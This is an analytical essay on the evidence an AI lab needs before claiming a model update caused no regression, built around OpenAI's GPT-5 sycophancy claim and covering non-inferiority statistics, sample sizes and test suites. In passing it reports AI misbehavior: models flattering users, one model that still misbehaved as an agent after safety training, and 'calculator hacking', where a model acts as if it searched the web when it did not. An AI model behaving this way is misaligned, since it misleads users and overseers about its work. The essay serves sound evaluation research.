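# How Much Evidence Should Back a Lab's Claim That a Model Update Caused No Regression

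## What a no-regression claim asserts

A no-regression claim is an AI company's public statement that a product update made nothing worse, or did not worsen one named behavior. On 15 August 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made such a claim about GPT-5, which it had released eight days earlier. The company wrote on X that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question", and added that "Internal tests show no rise in sycophancy compared to the previous GPT-5 personality" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*).

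Sycophancy in a chatbot means telling people what they want to hear, whether by praising weak work or by agreeing with something false. OpenAI had a particular reason to bring it up, because in April 2025 it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described as "overly flattering or agreeable". *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a study from the month before the GPT-5 post, also found that such training made models more sycophantic, even though the instructions for writing warmer replies required every factual detail to stay the same.

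The post contained no figures. In a longer entry from the same day in its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI said that users had found GPT-5 too reserved, and defined sycophancy as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". It said it had measured sycophancy with the internal tests it had described when GPT-5 came out, but it gave no score for either version.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (7 August 2025) reports scores for those earlier tests. On a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad answer, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's fast everyday model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. All of these numbers describe GPT-5 before the update, and neither the post, the release note nor the card shows how sycophantic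 the warmer version was.

### What an update can change

A behavioral update is any change to a deployed AI product that alters how it responds. A regression occurs when, after an update, the product gets worse at something the earlier version did acceptably. Either can happen without a new model.

The deepest change is to the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Companies usually adjust them through post-training, a later stage in which a scoring rule rewards some answers over others. OpenAI made GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o by scoring sample answers for sycophancy and using the score as the reward. A company can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. OpenAI called system prompts easy to modify but more limited in their effect than post-training. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a system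 prompt edit in January 2026 that was meant to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

An update can also change a model's settings, such as how long it reasons before answering, or its harness, the software that manages its tools, memory, settings and prompts. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI improved ChatGPT's ability to find details in a user's past chats, which changed the information available to the model.

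Finally, serving software runs the model on the company's computers and directs requests to it. GPT-5 launched with an automatic switch that sent some questions to a fast model and others to a slower reasoning model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the switch broke for part of the first day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

A statement that a model's weights are unchanged does not establish that its behavior is unchanged. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Changelog*, a log for software developers, announced that two models now ran about 40% faster with the same weights. That leaves open whether their answers changed. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a guide from the maker of the Claude models, acknowledges that updates to the surrounding infrastructure occasionally produce minor differences in behavior even though the weights are fixed.

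Developers who use a model through an API have some protection against change because they can request a snapshot, a version meant to stay fixed under its own name. They can also request an alias, a name that the provider can point at newer versions. In Anthropic's scheme, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot, and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest snapshot of that version. The newer claude-sonnet-4-6 is also a snapshot, although its name has no date. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model currently in ChatGPT, and the company moved it to a new version in June 2026 and again in August. People who use the ChatGPT app get whatever model OpenAI is serving that day.

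The August 2025 post did not mention the API. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone about to launch a product built on GPT-5 asked whether the change affected only the app, and complained that "Great question!" had begun to appear in responses.

Companies describe updates mainly in release notes and system cards. Release notes are a running log, often with a few sentences per change, mostly about what improved. They can contain very little detail. In August 2024, OpenAI began an entry on GPT-4o with "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and conceded that measuring and communicating changes in behavior was a research problem. A system card is a longer report, usually published with a major model, that describes safety tests and their results.

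OpenAI released the warmer GPT-5 with a release note but no system card. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that October, included some scores comparing the model with its successor, released on 3 October, but the tests did not cover sycophancy.

### The six parts of a claim

To check a no-regression claim, a reader needs to know what changed, which baseline version the company compared it with, and which users and prompts the comparison covered. The reader also needs to know what the company measured, how large a worsening the test ruled out, and with what confidence. OpenAI's post gave one of these six details in full and two in part.

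| Part of the claim | In the post of 15 August 2025 | In the release note |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Partly: a warmer tone, but not how OpenAI produced it | The change is to the default personality |
| Baseline version | Yes: the previous GPT-5 personality | The same |
| Users and prompts covered | No | Only through a reference to the system card |
| Measure | Partly: internal tests of sycophancy | A definition, and a reference to the system card |
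| Largest worsening ruled out | No | No |
| Confidence | No | No |

The choice of baseline can decide whether an update counts as a regression. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compared GPT-5.1 Instant with two earlier versions on a set of tests for disallowed content. The new model beat the 15 August version on every test but did slightly worse than the 3 October version on four, including mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot). OpenAI reported both comparisons, but a company could report only the first and claim no regression.

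Retelling a claim can also obscure its baseline. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reported the August assurance as "no increase in flattery, which had been a problem with GPT-4o". A reader could easily conclude that GPT-4o was the baseline.

Coverage is harder to reconstruct because the system card describes both a fixed set of test messages and a measurement on live traffic, and the release note doesn't specify whether OpenAI repeated both. An average over typical messages might also miss a rise confined to a small group, such as people in distress.

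The release note defines sycophancy more narrowly than OpenAI did in the spring. It mentions flattery but not agreement, so a model that calmly endorsed a user's false belief might pass. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that the company had not explained how praising users' inputs differs from sycophancy. The release note does distinguish them, by calling sycophancy "excessive" and "insincere", but someone still has to decide where ordinary praise ends. Without sample prompts or the scoring rules, outsiders can't see where OpenAI drew the line. The same complaint applies to its other tests. Willison's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, a comment on the document of the same name, found "vanishingly little detail" about what one internal benchmark contained.

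The most important omissions from OpenAI's sentence are size and confidence, because without them readers can't tell how large a rise the test could have missed. The launch score was 0.052. If, for illustration, chance alone could move a result on this test by 0.02 in either direction, the warmer model's true level could be 0.07, about a third higher, and the test might still show no clear rise. If chance could move the result by only 0.002, the same finding would be far more reassuring.

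### Three readings of "no regression"

Because such claims usually omit the size and the confidence, readers can take them in three ways that differ greatly in strength.

At its weakest, a no-regression claim means that the company looked for a drop and did not detect one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a typical example when it compares the model with the previous one across nine categories of disallowed content: "For most categories, regressions are not statistically significant." Chance could plausibly account for most of the falls. That is useful to know, but a poor test makes this result easier to get. With ten prompts, almost any update would pass. OpenAI warned in the GPT-5.1 addendum that its early measurements on live users had "wide error bars", because the target behavior was rare and the trials were small.

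A stronger reading is that the company ruled out any drop larger than a stated margin, which is the largest drop it will tolerate. The company has to set the margin before the test and then collect enough data to show that any true drop is smaller. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. It takes more evidence than failing to find a drop, because a noisy result now counts against the claim instead of for it. The conclusion holds only for the behaviors and kinds of prompts tested.

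OpenAI's own figures show how these two readings differ. Its system cards score models on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. Higher scores are better. On four groups of jailbreak prompts, GPT-5's fast model scored 0.934, 0.948, 0.978 and 0.967 at launch. The 15 August version scored 0.926, 0.942, 0.967 and 0.954, according to the October addendum. All four scores were lower, by 0.006 to 0.013.

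OpenAI had made no promise about jailbreaks, and the two sets of results come from separate publications, so a change in the test or its scoring could explain the gap. If the company had claimed no regression, the accuracy of the claim would depend on its wording. "We detected no drop" would be true if differences this small are within the noise. "We ruled out a drop of more than 0.02" might be true or false, depending on how many prompts each score was based on. "Nothing got worse" would poorly describe the results, since all four scores fell.

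The strongest reading of a no-regression claim, and probably how many users understand it, is that nobody will find anything worse. No amount of testing can establish this, because a test samples only some prompts and behaviors, while the claim covers every user and every use. OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by late September 2025. A problem that affected one in 10,000 of them would reach more than 70,000 people, yet a test of a few thousand messages could easily miss it.

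A company also can't test for a problem it hasn't thought to measure. The October addendum introduced tests for emotional reliance and for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. Neither test existed when OpenAI gave its assurance in August. OpenAI later ran them on the version of 15 August, which gave acceptable answers 50.7% of the time on the first and 27.3% on the second. OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases, so the scores don't reflect ordinary use. They also don't show that the warmer tone did harm, because OpenAI published no matching scores for the launch version.

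### When an update is a trade

Users also want different things, which makes the strongest reading hard to support even with better tests. In a post quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, Altman predicted that "most users" should like GPT-5 better after the change, and said the real solution was to let people customize its style. Some of the replies that Tom's Guide collected were hostile. One user wanted the model to "dispense information parsimoniously" and not to pretend to be human. For that user, the added warmth was a regression, even if OpenAI's sycophancy scores had not changed.

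Trading quality for speed raises the same difficulty. In September 2025 OpenAI let paying users choose how long GPT-5 would think before answering. It made a shorter setting, Standard, the default, and kept the previous default for Plus subscribers under the name Extended. On 10 January 2026 it shortened Standard thinking for the newer GPT-5.2, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. That preference is a summary over many people and questions. Someone converting units gets a faster answer and loses nothing, but someone checking a long proof may get a worse answer and may not realize that the setting has changed. Whether the update improved the product on balance depends on how much weight the company gives to each of them, and a test can inform that choice but can't settle it.

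The January change also accidentally shortened Extended thinking for people who had chosen slower answers. OpenAI restored the Extended setting on 4 February but kept the cut to Standard.

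## How much data it takes to rule out a worsening

How reassuring it is that a company detected no rise in some bad behavior depends heavily on how many replies it tested.

Suppose a company collects 500 replies from the old version of a chatbot and 500 from the new one, and marks each reply as sycophantic or not. The old version is sycophantic in 5% of replies, close to the 0.052 that GPT-5 scored at launch. The update raises the true rate to 7%, a 40% relative increase, but the company will probably not detect it with samples of this size.

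Two samples of 500 will rarely give the same count even if nothing has changed. The standard error measures how far apart chance alone tends to push the two rates:

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates, and n is the number of replies from each version. In the example, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. In an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, a gap is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.9 points. That threshold limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good. But if the true rate rises by 2 points, the measured gap will usually be smaller than 2.9 points.

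A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect when the effect is real. Here the power is about 27%, so the company misses the rise about 73% of the time and can then truthfully report no significant difference. With 100 replies per version, the company would miss the rise more than 90% of the time. To catch it 80% of the time, it would need about 2,200 replies per version.

Published results for real models show the same weakness. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared original models with compressed copies, which are stored at lower numerical precision to make them cheaper to run. Of the 309 comparisons based on one vendor's releases, only 19 showed a significant difference in accuracy. Of the other 290, just 50 had enough data to rule out a change of more than 2 points in either direction. The remaining 240 supported neither conclusion.

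Since 1985, US drug regulations have called for a company trying to show that two drugs are similar to assess whether its study could have detected a difference. The Food and Drug Administration quotes the rule in its guidance document *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016).

### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the update is unacceptably worse, and the company has to collect enough data to reject that assumption. Let d be the true change in the rate of bad replies (new minus old), and let M be the margin. The two hypotheses are:

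- Null hypothesis: d ≥ M. The update is worse by at least the margin.
- Alternative hypothesis: d < M. The update may be somewhat worse, equal or better, but any worsening is smaller than the margin.

With M fixed in advance, the company measures both versions and calculates an upper limit for the worsening:

Upper bound = observed difference + 1.645 × SE

This is a one-sided 95% confidence bound. If the company repeated the whole exercise many times, the bound would be above the true difference about 95% of the time. The update passes if the bound is below M.

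If both versions score exactly 5% on their 500 replies, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so the upper bound is about 2.3 points. This rules out a larger rise, but the new version's true rate could still be above 7%. The update would fail if the company had set a margin of 1 point, or even 2.

The number of replies needed from each version is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (M − d)²

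Setting z₁ to 1.645 limits the chance of passing an update that is worse by the full margin to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives 80% power. Planners often assume the true change d is zero. With rates of 5% and a 1-point margin, the formula gives about 5,900 replies per version, nearly twelve times as many as in the example. Because the margin is squared, halving it quadruples the data required.

The amount of data needed depends heavily on the assumed value of d. For an 80% chance of passing, the company needs about 24,600 replies per version if the update raised the rate by half a point, but only about 2,500 if the update lowered it by half a point. Even an update that changes nothing will fail one time in five at 80% power. This test therefore gives the company a reason to collect more data, whereas a test that only requires finding no significant difference gives it a reason to collect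 less.

An update can pass even when the data show that it made sycophancy worse. Suppose the company collects 50,000 replies from each version and measures sycophancy rates of 5.0% for the old one and 5.5% for the new one. The upper bound on the increase is about 0.7 points, so the update passes with a 1-point margin, even though the same data clearly show a rise. The FDA's guidance includes a similar case, in which a drug meets the non-inferiority standard but is nevertheless inferior. The company could honestly say that it ruled out a rise of 1 point or more, but not that it found no rise.

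The confidence level is also a choice. The FDA normally uses a stricter one-sided level of 2.5%, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and raises the number of replies needed from 5,900 to about 7,500.

### Running both versions on the same prompts

The calculation so far assumes that the two versions answered different prompts. If the company gives both versions the same prompts, it can analyse the differences prompt by prompt. This paired comparison usually takes much less data because neither version can get harder prompts by chance.

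Most prompts then drop out of the calculation. If both versions flatter the user, or neither does, the prompt contributes nothing to the difference between them. Only prompts on which the verdict changes matter. If q is the share of such prompts, and the true change is zero, the sample size becomes:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × q / M²

If the verdict changes on 4% of prompts, half in each direction, ruling out a worsening of 1 percentage point takes about 2,500 prompts. If the verdicts on the two versions were unrelated, they would differ on 9.5% of prompts, and testing both versions on the same prompts would not reduce the number needed.

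| Margin | Highest new rate still allowed, from 5% | Replies per version, different prompts | Shared prompts, 4% changing verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7% | 1,500 | 620 |
| 1 point | 6% | 5,900 | 2,500 |
| 0.5 points | 5.5% | 23,500 | 9,900 |
| 0.1 points | 5.1% | 587,000 | 247,000 |

A company can't know q until it has run both versions, but it can roughly estimate it from earlier tests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the variance of the paired difference is roughly p(1 − p) when each model answers each question once, where p is one model's score. For a 5% rate, this implies that about 4.75% of verdicts would change and that the company would need about 2,900 prompts. Wang studied tests of skills such as coding and mathematics, so the company would need to check the figure for sycophancy.

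An unchanged model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same model twice on the same questions, with settings that should in theory have produced identical answers. Tiny rounding errors still flipped 1.3% of the answers between right and wrong, and changing the hardware or the serving software flipped up to 2.8%. The overall score barely moved because the flips in each direction nearly cancelled out.

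Kübler and colleagues at Amazon also calculated that, with typical figures for a compressed model, a lab that ignores the pairing would overestimate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. The lab could then dismiss a real decline as noise. They detected a drop of only 0.3 points with a paired test on about 20,000 questions.

For a 2-point margin, Singh calculated that testing a compressed model typically takes about 2,160 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but only about 750 from GPQA, a harder science test, because compression changed more verdicts on MMLU. These counts are right for a one-sided non-inferiority test, which only has to rule out a large worsening. Singh presents them as counts for an equivalence test, which has to rule out a large change in either direction, but there they give about 60% power instead of the intended 80%.

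Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing questions that are unlikely to flip. In one large test, nearly half of the questions got the same verdict in all ten trial runs. Removing them works well for detecting a decline, but in a non-inferiority test the lab also has to adjust the margin. If it drops half the questions and none of them would have changed, every difference in the overall score doubles, so a 1-point margin on the full set becomes 2 points on the shortened one.

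Looking at individual prompts also reveals changes that don't show up in the average. Singh's full data cover 1,707 comparisons, each between one compressed model and its original on one test. The two accuracy scores were exactly equal in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. A non-inferiority test on the average would not protect a user whose questions were among those that got worse.

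### Related prompts and repeated replies

All of these sample sizes assume that each prompt supplies independent information, but often it doesn't. A lab might write 100 situations in which a user wants praise and then phrase each one in five ways. If a model flatters the user in one phrasing, it will probably do so in the others, so the 500 replies contain less information than 500 unrelated ones would.

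Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, brought the standard statistical treatment of this problem to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The paper recommends grouping related questions into clusters and calculating the standard error from the clusters. This made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and nearly twice as large on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in many languages.

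Tripling the standard error means a lab needs nine times as much data for the same precision. In the worked example, if all five phrasings of a situation always got the same verdict, the 500 replies would give only as much information as 100 independent ones. The company could then rule out only a rise of more than about 5 points, instead of 2.3. Real clusters usually fall between that extreme and full independence. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out a non-inferiority test for clustered data, so a lab can make both corrections together.

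Repeated sampling helps with a different source of error. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce flattery on one attempt and honest criticism on the next. A lab can reduce this randomness by collecting several replies to each prompt and averaging them. Miller's sample-size formula separates the two kinds of error:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × ( ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂ ) / δ²

The term ω² measures how much the true gap between the versions varies from prompt to prompt, σ₁² and σ₂² measure the randomness of each version's replies, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of replies per prompt. Miller wrote the formula for detecting a difference of size δ with a two-sided test, where z₁ is 1.96. For a non-inferiority test, assuming the true change is zero, the margin M replaces δ and z₁ becomes 1.645.

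In the paired example, the 4% of changed verdicts gives a total variance of 0.04. Suppose 0.01 of that comes from lasting differences between the versions and 0.03 from random variation in their replies. With one reply per prompt, the company needs about 2,500 prompts. With ten replies per prompt, the variance falls to 0.013 and the company needs only about 800 prompts. But it has to generate about 8,000 replies from each version, so the method makes most sense when good prompts are scarce and replies are easy to generate. The company also has to average the ten replies into one score per prompt, because counting them as ten independent results would overstate its precision.

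Wang later measured how much this helps in practice. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a lab comparing two typical models with separate error bars needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing or averaging alone reduces that to about 8 points, and the two together reduce it to between 2 and 4. Wang also found that in paired comparisons, randomness in the answers usually contributes more error than the choice of questions. But repetition can't make up for having too few prompts, because it doesn't reduce ω².

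Miller advises against removing the randomness by turning down the temperature (the setting that controls how varied a model's replies are) unless the lab wants to know how the model behaves at that lower setting. The change can shift the average score, and in some cases it makes the remaining error larger. A simpler objection for a no-regression claim is that users would get replies at a different setting from the one the lab tested.

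Labs often score replies with a judge model, an AI model that grades another model's answers. Different judges give different grades, and adding more prompts doesn't reduce this further source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges score 141 replies on a safety test. The choice of judge accounted for about 44% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements over particular replies accounted for another 17%. In tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so an error bar reported as 2 points should have been roughly 4 to 7.

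Collecting more replies makes this mistake worse, because the error bar narrows around one judge's opinion. Using several judges works better. In Messing's safety test, three judges and three versions of the prompt cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, while a larger design at 120 times the cost gained only about 5% more.

These figures describe the error in a single model's score. Comparing two versions removes some of that error, because a judge that is equally strict with both shifts their scores in the same direction. But a judge may also react to style. If it mistakes warmth for flattery, or misses flattery in a warm reply, it will treat the two versions differently if one is warmer than the other. Judges can also agree with each other without measuring the right thing.

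### Rare harms

A 1-point margin is of little use for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, because the rate could rise to eleven times its old level and the update would still pass. Rare harms need a much smaller margin, and a lab may run its entire test without seeing a single case.

A test with no failures still limits how high the failure rate could be. If a harm has probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 trials with no failures, a lab can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, but it can't rule out a rate just under that.

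A 0.1% failure rate can affect many people when a product is popular. OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week of the kind tested, a rate of 0.1% would mean 500,000 harmful conversations every week. To get the upper limit down to 500 a week, the company would need three million trials without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

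The rule of three applies to one version's failure rate, whereas a no-regression claim compares two versions. If neither version fails in 3,000 trials, both rates are probably below 0.1%, but the new rate could still be several times the old one. If the old rate is exactly 0.1%, the company would need about 12,400 replies from each version to rule out a doubling, even if the update had changed nothing.

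The choice between a margin in points and a ratio therefore matters most when the baseline is low. The FDA describes facing this choice with drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. As general care improved, fewer patients died, so a fixed number of percentage points became a larger share of the remaining deaths. Developers of later drugs used a ratio of death rates. AI companies will face a similar problem if they make a bad behavior rarer, because a margin in points that was strict for an early model may be lax for its successor.

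A lab can find more failures by using prompts designed to provoke them. Comparing versions then takes less data, but the resulting failure rate can't be converted directly into a number of affected users.

### How drug regulators justify a margin

The sample-size formulas take the margin as given. Choosing it is harder, and drug regulators have argued about it for decades.

Drug researchers often need non-inferiority trials because it would be unethical to give patients a placebo when an effective drug exists, so they compare the new drug with the existing one instead. The FDA uses two margins in such trials. M1 is the entire benefit of the existing drug over a placebo, estimated from earlier trials. If the new drug loses less than M1 of that benefit, it must be better than a placebo. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of benefit, and it cannot be greater than M1.

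The FDA illustrates this with a trial that compared reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug, with an older one, streptokinase. Earlier trials suggested that streptokinase reduced deaths after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points. To be cautious, the FDA used the lower end of the confidence interval, 2.1 points, as M1. It then judged that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. The trial ruled out an increase in deaths of 1.05 points, and the FDA approved reteplase.

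M1 comes from data, but M2 is a judgment influenced by practical concerns. The FDA acknowledges that large heart trials rarely use an M2 below half of M1, even where a smaller one might make clinical sense, because the trials would become too big to run. For antibiotics, whose benefits are often much larger, the FDA commonly accepts a margin of 10 to 15 percentage points.

Applying this method mechanically would give poor results for chatbots. GPT-5 scored 0.052 for sycophancy at launch, 0.093 lower than GPT-4o. If that whole improvement were M1 and the company had to preserve half of it, a new version could pass with a score of almost 0.099, nearly double GPT-5's score at launch.

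The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*, which opened for public comment in November 2025, warns against this kind of reasoning. Even when a drug has a large benefit, it notes, losing much of it isn't necessarily acceptable. A company that wants to show its drug is nearly as good as another has to explain what the loss would mean for patients. The draft recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, particularly where clinical evidence is sparse.

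The European draft also covers safety, which the FDA's guidance leaves out. For safety, the margin is an acceptable increase in risk. This is a better model for sycophancy, which is more like a side effect of a chatbot than a loss of its main benefit. With 500 million weekly users and one relevant reply each, a one-percentage-point margin would allow up to five million additional sycophantic replies a week. To justify that margin, a company would have to explain how those replies were likely to affect the people who received them.

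The two regulators differ on whether a drug's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows one if the drug has been shown to have some important advantage, such as better safety. Under the European draft, companies could not widen the margin at the planning stage on the basis of expected advantages. They would have to demonstrate the advantage separately and weigh it against any loss afterward. The European approach seems safer for a chatbot update meant to add warmth, because it would keep a company from using the expected appeal of a warmer model to justify more flattery before establishing that users liked the change.

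### Who should set the margin for a chatbot

AI researchers have started to state margins and give reasons for them. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) sets a very small margin in advance because it is below any difference that would plausibly matter and about as large as the random variation between training runs. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points for compressed coding models and reports that its main verdicts would be the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1. This check is useful, although the range is narrow.

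*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of models that make decisions automatically, uses a margin of 2 points and notes that this is the smallest its paired comparisons can show. Under the European draft, that reason alone would not justify the margin. The draft says that if a trial of feasible size can't exclude an important loss, researchers should admit this instead of using "an arbitrary achievable margin". But the study also advises using a smaller margin where a wrong action would be especially harmful, and its software allows this.

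That advice suggests a way to divide the work of setting a margin. The company knows the product and has the data, so it is the obvious party to propose one, but it also wants to release the update and doesn't bear most of the harm if the margin is too generous. Users bear more of the harm but disagree about what they can tolerate. A 1-point rise in flattery may matter a great deal to a clinic that uses a chatbot to talk to distressed patients, but not to someone who asks it for birthday messages. If the company published the upper bound from its test along with its own margin, each user could apply their own standard to the same result. For severe harms that users can't judge or avoid, there is a stronger case for an outside body to set the limit, as regulators do for drugs.

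Some statisticians would reply that any such number is arbitrary. EFSPI, a federation of European drug-industry statisticians, made this complaint about M2 in its response to the FDA's 2010 draft, calling the choice "subjective and probably in many cases not well-understood". It argued that a company should only have to meet M1 to show that a drug works. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reported that the FDA's final version did not offer a new definition.

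The complaint is partly right. Data can't show that a 1-point rise in sycophancy is tolerable and a 1.2-point rise is not. A stated margin can also make a weak test look rigorous. A company that chose a 5-point margin would allow sycophancy to double from 5% to 10%, and would need only about 235 replies per version for an 80% chance of passing.

A test with no stated margin still has one in practice, because it can rule out only changes above some size. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, or nearly so, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Anyone who accepted one of these claims accepted the risk of a change too small for the test to rule out. If a company finds equal 5% rates in 500 replies from each version and announces "no rise", it is in effect using a margin of 2.3 points. Stating that number would let users object that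 it is too large.

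## Whether a test suite would catch a regression

A tight statistical bound on a change in score is useful only if the score would move when the product got worse. Suppose a company tests a million replies with a scoring rule that almost never counts a reply as sycophantic. Both versions of the model score near zero, so the company can correctly rule out a rise of 0.1 points, but users have almost no evidence about whether the new version flatters them more.

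Programmers have long kept collections of tests and rerun all of them after each change to catch anything the change has broken. They call this regression testing. A test for an online shop might check that a $100 order with 8% tax comes to $108. If someone rewrites the code that applies discounts and the total becomes $107, the test fails.

This works because the shop's software gives the same total every time and only one total is right. A chatbot that comments on a business plan words its reply differently each time, and many different replies could be good. A test that compared the new reply with a stored copy of the old one would fail after every update, and often when nothing had been updated. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a frozen set of cases whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. The tester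 then looks for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, rather than checking that the text is identical. That suits requirements that can be stated precisely, such as that a reply must be valid JSON, a format that other programs read. It is much harder to check whether a reply flatters the user.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, tried the approach on a small scale. They wrote 25 coding prompts and ran each by hand three to five times on seven Claude models. The models handled database and login code reliably, but not tasks that required a strict output format. One model wrapped its output in extra data, and another wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. A single score for correct code could have hidden these failures.

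The study's results are also hard to interpret. One function passed every test on one day and failed one the next, which Chishti and colleagues took as a hint that Anthropic had silently changed something. But they also saw identical prompts pass on one run and fail on another, so chance could explain the difference. Some of their comparisons were between larger and smaller models rather than between an old version and its replacement, and they set their pass marks by intuition.

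### What goes into a suite

Most suites start with fixed prompts, which allow paired comparisons and let a lab track one measure across many updates. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that takes this approach with text classifiers. It stores the test set with a hash, a code computed from the set's contents that reveals any later edit. In a pilot with four successive versions, the tool flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, and 11 of those regressions were serious enough to block a release.

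Fixed prompts become less useful over time because developers who see scores on the same prompts every week tend to keep changes that raise those scores, and the prompts can leak into training data. Fresh prompts guard against this. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, held back 11,951 questions from every model during development and repeated their main checks on those. A lab that writes fresh prompts has to run the old model on them too, because its old scores came from different questions.

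A suite also needs long conversations and tasks in which the model works as an agent, using software tools. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites two studies that show why. Kirgis and colleagues ran the same tests on ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name. In long conversations, its mix of helpful and harmful behavior had reversed by the second round. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misbehaving model more safety training on chat-style prompts. It then did well on chat tests but still misbehaved as an agent.

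Handwritten prompts can be narrow or unlike real use, as Sheahan and Carroll noted in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). Labs can avoid this by testing on real traffic. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains how OpenAI now does this. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply from each and has the new model write another. Judge models then count how often the new replies show each of 20 kinds of bad behavior. After release, OpenAI repeats the count on real traffic to see whether the first count was an accurate forecast.

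*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports results based on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For behaviors whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, was correct in 7 of 13.

A no-regression claim, however, usually concerns smaller changes. In a test planned in advance for GPT-5.4, the researchers found no evidence overall that replays predicted rates better than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. Among the nine behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the replays predicted the rate better for only three. So a replay can warn of a large rise, but when it shows little change, it adds little to the assumption that nothing changed.

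The replays also greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. OpenAI says the method can't measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It also replays only one reply, so it can't show how the conversation would continue after the user responded to the new model.

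Agent tasks are harder to replay, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls and it would be risky to let an unreleased model act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model shown a real run and a simulated one picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, after they gave the imitating model the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access.

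Human raters can compare two replies without knowing which version wrote them, and they notice problems of tone that are hard to put into a rule. But they are slow, disagree with each other, and may prefer the reply that flatters them. Labs can have raters check a sample of judge models' grades. Labs can also use judge models to look for problems that no test covers. OpenAI has used them to search past conversations for signs that the user was becoming unhappy. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behavior. A lab could turn such cases into new test prompts.

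### Losses that the average hides

Suppose the old version of a chatbot answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The new version gets 50 of those wrong but gets 50 right that the old one missed. Both versions score 70%, yet the new one fails on about 7% of the questions the old one answered correctly.

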